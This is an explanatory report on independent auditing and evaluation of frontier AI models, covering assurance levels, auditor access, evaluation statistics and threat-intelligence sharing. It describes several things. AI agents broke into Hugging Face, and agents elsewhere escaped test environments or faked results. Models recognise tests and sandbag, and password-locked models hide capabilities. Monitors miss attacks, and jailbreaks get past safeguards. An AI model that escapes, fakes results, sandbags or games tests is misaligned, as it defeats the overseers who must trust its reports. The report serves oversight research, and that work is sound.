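# Third-party verification of AI model safety: independent auditors and shared threat intelligence

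## What is third-party verification, and why is it wanted?

In third-party verification of AI safety, a body that neither built the system nor buys it checks the developer's safety claims. Most of these claims come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance. Nonprofit research groups, commercial testing firms and government institutes do the checking. In a related activity, threat intelligence sharing, organisations that do not fully trust one another exchange warnings about attacks, flaws and dangerous capabilities. In both cases, outsiders have to rely on statements whose full evidence they will probably never see.

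### What a safety claim is about

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 makes a qualified claim about whether the model helps people build weapons. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts whose skill limits the development of novel weapons.

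A model is a program trained to turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Its weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusted, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse or misbehaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks them. The same model can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A claim that "Claude" will not help with a weapon could therefore be true of one product and doubtful for the other.

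Companies make such claims in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the company ran and their results. The weapons judgment above is one of the assessments Anthropic made under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

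To check that judgment, evaluators have to test the model with its safeguards off, because an attacker may get round them, and then test how well the safeguards hold. They need to know enough biology to tell whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory. They also have to confirm that they are testing the version on sale and that the threshold between "known" and "novel" is sensible.

### Who could check it

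An AI company knows the most about its own model because it has the weights, the training records and the staff who built the system. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits, see two weaknesses in self-assessment. A close-knit team can persuade itself to dismiss its doubts, and a company racing to release a product has reason to press its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early.

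Customers want third-party verification because they can't check every safety claim themselves. A bank that buys access to a model can and should test it on the bank's own work, but it sees only the finished product and is unlikely to employ anyone who can assess a claim about weapons risks. If every buyer tried to assess such claims, they would all repeat the same expensive work. Brundage and colleagues expect shared, independent assessments to help, much as standard assurance reports let companies without much in-house expertise adopt cloud computing.

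That leaves third parties, whose independence varies. METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do on long tasks, is a well-known example. It runs on donations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, and losing that access would hurt its work.

Some checks can be done without anyone's permission. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, but common bypass techniques got past them, and each platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. The investigators used research, surveillance and expert interviews to confirm that the plans were viable. The platforms assembled existing information in hours, a task that might have taken a person weeks or months.

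GAO's method is good at refuting a claim but poor at supporting one. A single success shows that safeguards can fail. If the investigators had failed, that would have shown only that they did not get past the safeguards with the techniques and time they had. To support the claim that a model is safe in some respect, an outsider needs to know how the developer tested it, what the model can do without safeguards, and what else the developer saw.

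### Evaluation, audit, certification, inspection

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes safety evaluations as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and concedes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) applies to such tests two questions that students ask about published papers in journal clubs: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does the measurement support? For example, a model's low score on a written biology exam doesn't establish whether it could coach a novice at a laboratory bench.

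An audit is a structured examination of systems, records and practices against stated claims or standards, ending in a conclusion. Evaluations are one source of evidence. For the weapons claim, an auditor might run new tests, but would also ask whether the company ran the tests it described, which results it left out, who decided that the model fell below the threshold and what that person had read. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus mainly on the company as a whole, because an auditor can be right about one component and still wrong about the company's overall risk, which includes harm that an unreleased model could do inside the company.

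Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a set standard, often with a mark that buyers recognise. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Miles Brundage comparing AI to vacuum cleaners, whose batteries an independent laboratory has tested so that they do not catch fire. The comparison makes AI look somewhat easier to certify than it is, because battery fires are a well-understood failure with settled tests, and frontier AI has few such tests.

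In a government inspection, the examiner is a public authority that may have legal power to enter premises, demand documents and impose penalties. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies that test models before release, but they do so with the companies' agreement, so their work is closer to third-party evaluation than to government inspection.

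A company can easily pass an audit that measures it only against its own promises if those promises are weak. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues on roughly these grounds for an independent "crash test" of the product, with CAISI, working with other agencies and outside experts, setting the acceptable level of risk. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, gives some support to this concern. It found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice, which works only as far as those exist.

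### Why publication does not settle the matter

Some of the evidence behind safety claims could help people misuse a model, so companies can't safely take the simpler route of publishing everything. To support the weapons claim, a company would have to publish the questions, the model's best answers and an expert's notes on which answers would work, which comes close to publishing instructions. Developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use a model for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A full description of a filter would likewise help people get around it.

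Testers also keep some information secret. The security company Gray Swan publishes scores for how well models' safeguards hold against attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, but its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. A model trained on the test items can score well without being any safer. Companies also have ordinary trade secrets, such as training methods, that they would not give to their rivals.

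Even published evidence takes expertise to judge. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that harm from misalignment, roughly a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, is sufficiently contained. The argument has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and rates likelihoods in terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A member of the public could read all of it carefully and still be unable to tell whether the evidence justifies a rating of "somewhat unlikely".

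So some secrecy is justified, but it also makes weak claims hard to tell from strong ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies also have a lot of freedom in choosing tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. The market may then favor careless developers, who can make claims similar to those of careful ones while spending less on safety.

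OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is an example of this. Expert testers at the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious cases. The institute could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word, though it allows that the safeguards might be perfectly robust. That seems right, because nobody outside could show that OpenAI's statement was true, although nothing in the episode suggests it was false.

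There is some evidence that outside checks improve safety as well as reassuring people. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK and US institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. They also see a commercial case for verification, because buyers, insurers and investors face risks they cannot measure themselves. But their survey of other industries also gives reason not to expect too much, since audits failed at both Enron and Wirecard. They trace such failures to audit firms that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also report that the public has long expected financial audits to guarantee more than auditors undertake to do.

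### How threat intelligence differs from an audit

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods, exploitable flaws and dangerous capabilities, which defenders use to protect themselves. For example, in August 2026 METR (2026) described two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems. In one of them, in March, the attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information, but it still published the account so that others could see what such attacks look like and how it had responded.

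An audit examines one developer in depth and may take weeks or months. A warning has to reach many organisations quickly, and most of them need to know only enough to protect themselves. Both were needed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the company told the software supplier JFrog about a flaw the agents had exploited, and notified Hugging Face once it had traced the intrusion to its own models. The recipients could act on these warnings without assessing OpenAI's conduct. That assessment was a job for outsiders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent on OpenAI's premises.

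The risks of disclosure differ too. An auditor's evidence can expose the developer's secrets, while a warning about an attack can embarrass the victim who sends it and, if it is too detailed, help others copy the attack.

### From voluntary tests to a public demand

Outside testing of frontier models began as a private arrangement. According to Wikipedia, the researcher Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to form ARC Evals, which became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. By October 2024, METR was a research partner of what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute and a member of its US counterpart's consortium (METR, 2024). METR, Apollo Research and Gryphon had by then tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies took part voluntarily, and Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the wider research community could not corroborate the results. The UK institute,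 for example, had published findings on five models without naming them. At the end of 2025, most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user, and Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits but does not conduct them. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, reports that by May Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the July break-in at Hugging Face, six members of the House of Representatives from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers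 propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Testers told Axios that they sometimes got days with a new model where they had once had weeks, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that an evaluator who depends on companies for voluntary access has "to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had counted 44 incidents in which AI agents, models that act on their own through computers, had defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Three weeks later METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*,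 2026). The subcommittee's chairman said at the hearing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Common Dreams that month quoted two experts who said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

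## What can an auditor conclude, and how confidently?

Even an auditor who didn't need anyone's consent could support only certain kinds of conclusions. An audit report might state that a model showed a dangerous capability, that testers looked for one and did not find it, that a safeguard withstood the attacks they tried, or that the company followed its own procedure. Readers can easily confuse these conclusions, but each needs different evidence.

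### Four conclusions and their evidence

An auditor needs the least evidence to conclude that a model has a capability. One working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) is enough to show that the model can write one. The auditor has to show that the exploit runs, that the model rather than a helpful tester supplied the hard parts, and which version of the model produced it, with which tools and safeguards. One success doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or how much the model adds to what an attacker could find with a search engine.

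When testers report that they did not find a capability, the auditor's confidence that it is absent should depend on how thoroughly they searched. The auditor therefore needs a record of whether the testers switched off the safeguards, what tools they gave the model, how many attempts they allowed and how much they knew about the subject. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, adds that evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm before testing begins. The paper allows that this may be achievable for misuse by people, if evaluators can be justifiably confident of finding every route that a malicious person would find. It is harder when the threat is the model itself, which might find a route that no evaluator considered.

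An auditor who reports that a safeguard held needs to describe the attacks and prove that the tested safeguard matches the one in the product. The description should include the attackers' skill, time and number of attempts, because a filter that stops amateurs for an afternoon may not stop a specialist who has a week.

An auditor can determine whether a company followed its own procedure mainly from dated test results, release checklists, and interviews with the people who signed them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who repeats the company's internal capability tests and confirms that it respected its release gate, the conditions a model must meet before launch. An auditor can often be more certain of this than of anything about the model, because the procedure is written down and the decision is in the past. But compliance doesn't show that the procedure could have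 caught a dangerous model.

Anthropic's judgment about weapons combines two of these conclusions. It judged that the model could help with a known weapon, which is evidence of a capability. It also judged that the model fell short of replacing rare experts, which is a failure to find a capability. Anthropic rightly attached "some uncertainty" to the second judgment.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

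Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. How often might it still fail? Let p be the chance that it fails on a single request. The chance that it gets through n independent requests without failing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

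With 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If users then send a million similar requests, about 3,000 failures would still be consistent with the auditor's clean result. The bound is only a ceiling, and the true rate could be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million clean trials. If the model fails once in the original thousand, the bound rises to about 0.47%.

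These conclusions depend on assumptions that a test report may not state. The trials have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of 20 basic attacks may provide little more evidence than 20 trials, for which the bound is about 14%. The grader has to recognise every failure, since missing half of them doubles the bound. The test requests have to resemble real ones, and the model has to behave the same way in the test as in use.

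Attackers deliberately break the assumption about resemblance, because the calculation treats requests as random draws from a large pool and attackers look for requests that work. Even with random draws, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and reuse or share what works. For someone with a universal jailbreak like the one UK testers found for GPT-5.5, the failure rate could be close to 100%, regardless of the average over ordinary requests.

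The UK's AI Security Institute measured how much the choice of attacks matters when testing a monitor, a second AI that reviews what an AI agent does and flags anything harmful. Developers test monitors on fabricated examples of harmful activity because real ones are scarce before release. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. More trials would not have closed that gap, because an auditor who ran a million trials using only the attacks that were easiest to catch would get a precise miss rate that was about a hundred times too low for the hardest ones. The researchers say that showing that fabricated attacks represent what will happen in real use is still an unsolved problem.

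### Models that do less than they can

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, using good prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. If elicitation is weak, the auditor reports that a capability is absent when the testers only failed to bring it out. This risk is probably greatest with agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, conclude from a workshop that many existing evaluation practices don't suit systems that act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals.

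*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), which measures how well models can tell a test from real use, reports a clear example of weak elicitation. An earlier study had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well on GPT-4.1. When Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, some of the same models scored up to 0.08 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

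A model that can recognise a test is a problem for auditors. It might behave well because someone is watching, behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In any of these cases, the result describes how the model behaves in tests, not in use.

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the likely motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. This figure ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models,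 with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was that company's best, with OpenAI's figure rising from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. All three companies have released newer models since.

These figures need some care. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not look much like a company's own traffic. Scores also depended on which model had written the AI's side of the conversation. In a separate experiment, this accounted for about 11% of the variation, and all six models tested rated conversations involving Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Because the researchers asked the models outright, they treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. Even that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

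So the study shows that models can recognise many tests, but not that they change their behaviour as a result. Li and colleagues cite experiments that provide some evidence that they do. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness, the model's safety-relevant behaviour changed. Auditors can use this method only if they have access to the model's internals. Otherwise they rely largely on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from this written reasoning. It may be becoming less informative. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

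Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten and always behaves safely when it does. (The figure is invented and doesn't follow directly from the scores above.) Only about 100 of the auditor's 1,000 clean trials then show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. The bound on its failure rate in those cases is about 3%, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. The auditor would not know which 100 trials to count and would still report a bound of 0.3%.

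### Results that expire, and the case for auditing the company

A correct result can also become wrong within two weeks. The company may replace the model or change the software around it: the standing instructions, the filters, the tools the model can use, what it remembers about a user, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Relaxing one filter threshold could undo a finding about misuse even if the weights stay the same. They propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automated monitoring. The problem is worse for open-weight models because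 anyone who downloads one can modify it.

Configuration drift is, on their account, one of four ways that auditing a single component can mislead. An auditor may also pick the company's best-behaved product and overlook an internal research model with broader permissions. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window causes harm as an agent through a long chain of small steps. Finally, a company can protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

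Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance together. An inventory of the hardware could reveal a large training run the company had not mentioned. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

The summer's incidents strengthened this case. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release, until recently the common arrangement, could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be embedded in companies, with access much like an employee's. It was preparing to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. However, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments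 for Frontier AI* similarly argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It suggests that assessments start with how companies monitor their own agents, what they permit those agents to do, and how well they have aligned the models.

A conclusion about a whole company is harder to check than one about a model. Another tester can check whether a model refused a particular set of 1,000 requests, but the claim that a company manages its risks well depends much more on the auditor's judgment. Readers therefore need some way to tell how much evidence supports it.

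### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each level adds to the access of the one before, and from AAL-2 up, the auditor sees the company's full safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost figures are loose estimates.

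| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs and written reasoning of several model versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Also some of the model's internals, full safety cases, samples of logs and training data, incident records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more |
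| AAL-3, high | Also the full internals of every model, detailed records of computing use, and all relevant decisions and safety communications | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Also tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure, with short-notice visits to premises and staff | That well-studied cryptography is sound and that nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

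At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not deliberate concealment or capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation. The auditor could fairly conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but not that the system is safe from misuse by hackers.

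At AAL-2, an auditor starts to rely mainly on evidence gathered directly. The team repeats some of the company's own tests, compares what staff say in interviews with the written policies, and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose negligence or a company that published only its favourable results, but a hidden training run or a competent fraud would probably still go undetected. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

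They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, partly because the tools are missing. An auditor at AAL-3 should be able to state that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place. That requires tracking the company's chips closely enough to match their use to declared work. They describe this tracking as technically hard to do well. The auditor would also need cryptographic records of how each model was trained and automatic detection of changes in its behaviour. The institutions are missing too. A company would have to let auditors examine anything for years, someone else would have to pay them, and an oversight body would have to receive their full reports.

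The standard for AAL-4 comes from arms control and is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would assume that the party being audited is rich and determined to cheat. They would need chips that can prove which software they are running, and would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same facts. Whistleblowers would be rewarded for reporting stolen or unaccounted-for computing power, and governments would probably have to take part.

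The January estimate was that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. That now looks optimistic for AAL-3. In mid-November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a pilot that puts six people inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access", which is far less than years of authority to examine anything.

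### Is there anything to verify yet?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that better access and higher grades address the main difficulty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that checking safety cases and compliance is valuable, but argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when the risk is that people lose control of AI systems. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the tests. Nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Companies' public claims are also too general to prove or disprove, and no company's claims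 cover all the important questions.

Cotra argues that outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them inventively and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in going faster could join in, and readers could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job, which they can't do if an evaluator reports only a verdict. Cotra admits that METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in fell somewhat short of this, since it described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

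Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines the related problem of how to make sure that results are useful now that leading companies have promised to let outside evaluators in. Its distinction between access and evidence is sound, because an evaluator can have on-site access and every log file but still have no test that separates a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only while watched. Without such a test, deeper access gives the evaluator more material but doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

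The auditors' best reply is to make the claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while in use inside the company, and that monitors would detect reasoning aimed at it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is organised around these four claims.

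This answers the complaint that the claims are too vague. A single logged attempt at subversion inside the company would refute the claim that none occurred, and an auditor could find it without a settled theory of loss of control. But auditors still lack methods for showing that the claims are true. The claim about strong tests is hard to establish because a model may recognize that it is being tested. The claim that no attempt occurred depends on how good the monitoring was. A monitor as weak as the UK institute's was against the hardest attacks would have roughly a one-in-four chance of missing a single successful attack. Cotra is therefore right that an auditor can't yet certify that a model will stay under control. That is a reason to keep the conclusions narrow, but auditing needn't wait for the science of loss of control to mature, because an auditor can already catch a false claim,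 a skipped procedure or a selectively reported test.

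## How much access does an auditor need?

Auditors need different kinds of access to answer different questions. An ordinary account may be enough to find out whether a filter stops a known attack, but an auditor needs the company's own test records to catch selective reporting of test results. Companies and auditors tend to argue about "more" or "less" access without distinguishing between these kinds.

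### The ladder of access

The first four rows below concern the model. The last three concern the company that built it.

| What the auditor gets | A question it makes answerable |
|---|---|
| Replies | Does the model give usable help when someone asks for it in this way? |
| Word probabilities | When the model refused, how close did it come to complying? |
| Internal activations | Does anything inside the model separate its lies from its honest replies? |
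| Weights and fine-tuning | Would a little extra training bring out a dangerous skill that the model seems to lack? |
| Training data | Did training reward the behaviour that testers saw? |
| Logs | Has the model already done this in real use? |
| Documents and staff | Did the company know about a bad result before it released the model? |

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. An auditor who gets only replies sees only the tokens picked. Suppose a model refuses a request but had put a 30% probability on the word that would have opened a helpful answer. An auditor who can see the probabilities would know from that single reply how narrow the refusal was. Access to the probabilities reduces the number of replies needed much more when failures are rare, since an auditor with only replies would need tens of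 thousands of them to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance accurately. The method works only for harmful replies whose opening words the auditor thought to look for.

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from an input to a reply. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) illustrates their use with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor who sees only replies can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one who also sees activations can train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so isn't pandering to them.

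Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore estimate what it would do for someone who stole its weights, as well as for a paying customer.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) is the usual source for the claim that black-box access, meaning inputs and replies only, is not enough. There are far too many possible inputs to search, and the auditor can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum an auditor needs, which doesn't mean it is sufficient. They also argue that its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds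 only if the company gives the auditor the same system it gives its customers and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model before release, read its written reasoning, switch its filters off and try a version without refusal training. The middle level adds word probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed description of the company's own test methods. The highest adds full access to activations, complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. (Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, by contrast,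 grade how confident the auditor can be.) Charnock and colleagues think the middle level is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

Auditors also need time, which may be the scarcest kind of access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Internal documents are also of little use to evaluators who don't have time to read them.

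One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. For investigations of serious incidents, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour, according to The Decoder. It would also like them to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR's investigators got much less access during their six days at OpenAI. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved in the break-in. They could therefore study what that model had done, but couldn't test how it would behave in a similar situation with one detail changed.

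### Games with planted flaws

Researchers can test whether extra access helps by planting a flaw in a model and seeing which auditors find it, a setup they call an auditing game. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data uncovered it, while the team that could only query the model did not. This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors with deep access raise false alarms.

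*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models among those to be audited, and the auditors did badly. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, to simulate models that hide what they can do. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart, using transcripts, varied prompts and activations. It classified one model correctly, clearing one of the two underperformers and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

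The blue team got some useful information from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged deception in one of the underperformers, but they also raised false alarms on the distracting habits, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

Being allowed to train the models helped more than the score suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored both underperforming models to their full performance. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so the blue team still could not tell which ones had been underperforming. An auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is doesn't need to tell them apart, and can train the model before measuring it. But training on answers to questions from other tests did not work, so the auditor needs at least one correct answer to the kind of dangerous question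 at issue. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that underperforms unless given a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms to pursue a goal.

### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied access in smaller steps, and also varied the number of queries and the computing power, which an auditor can ask for too. They simulated the auditor with a probe trained to carry out the audit from whatever information it received, and measured computing power by the probe's size. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times with different random choices.

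The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes, then had the probe send each one between 4 and 100 queries. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With all but the smallest probes, going from few queries to many cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because anyone with enough of a classifier's outputs can calculate the gap.

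Access mattered most when the developer might be cheating. For this task the researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the fake response hard to spot, they used the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored how well the probe told fake responses from honest ones, again on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the classifier's raw score, which reflects its confidence, raised the result by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, which brought the average to only about 0.69 with everything visible. Using more than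 roughly 100 queries per classifier made little difference.

For lie detection the researchers used four open-weight language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe read a question and the model's reply and judged whether the reply was a lie. In the training examples, an instruction that the probe could not see had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. These are the average scores, on the same scale:

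| | 100 example conversations | 3,000 example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

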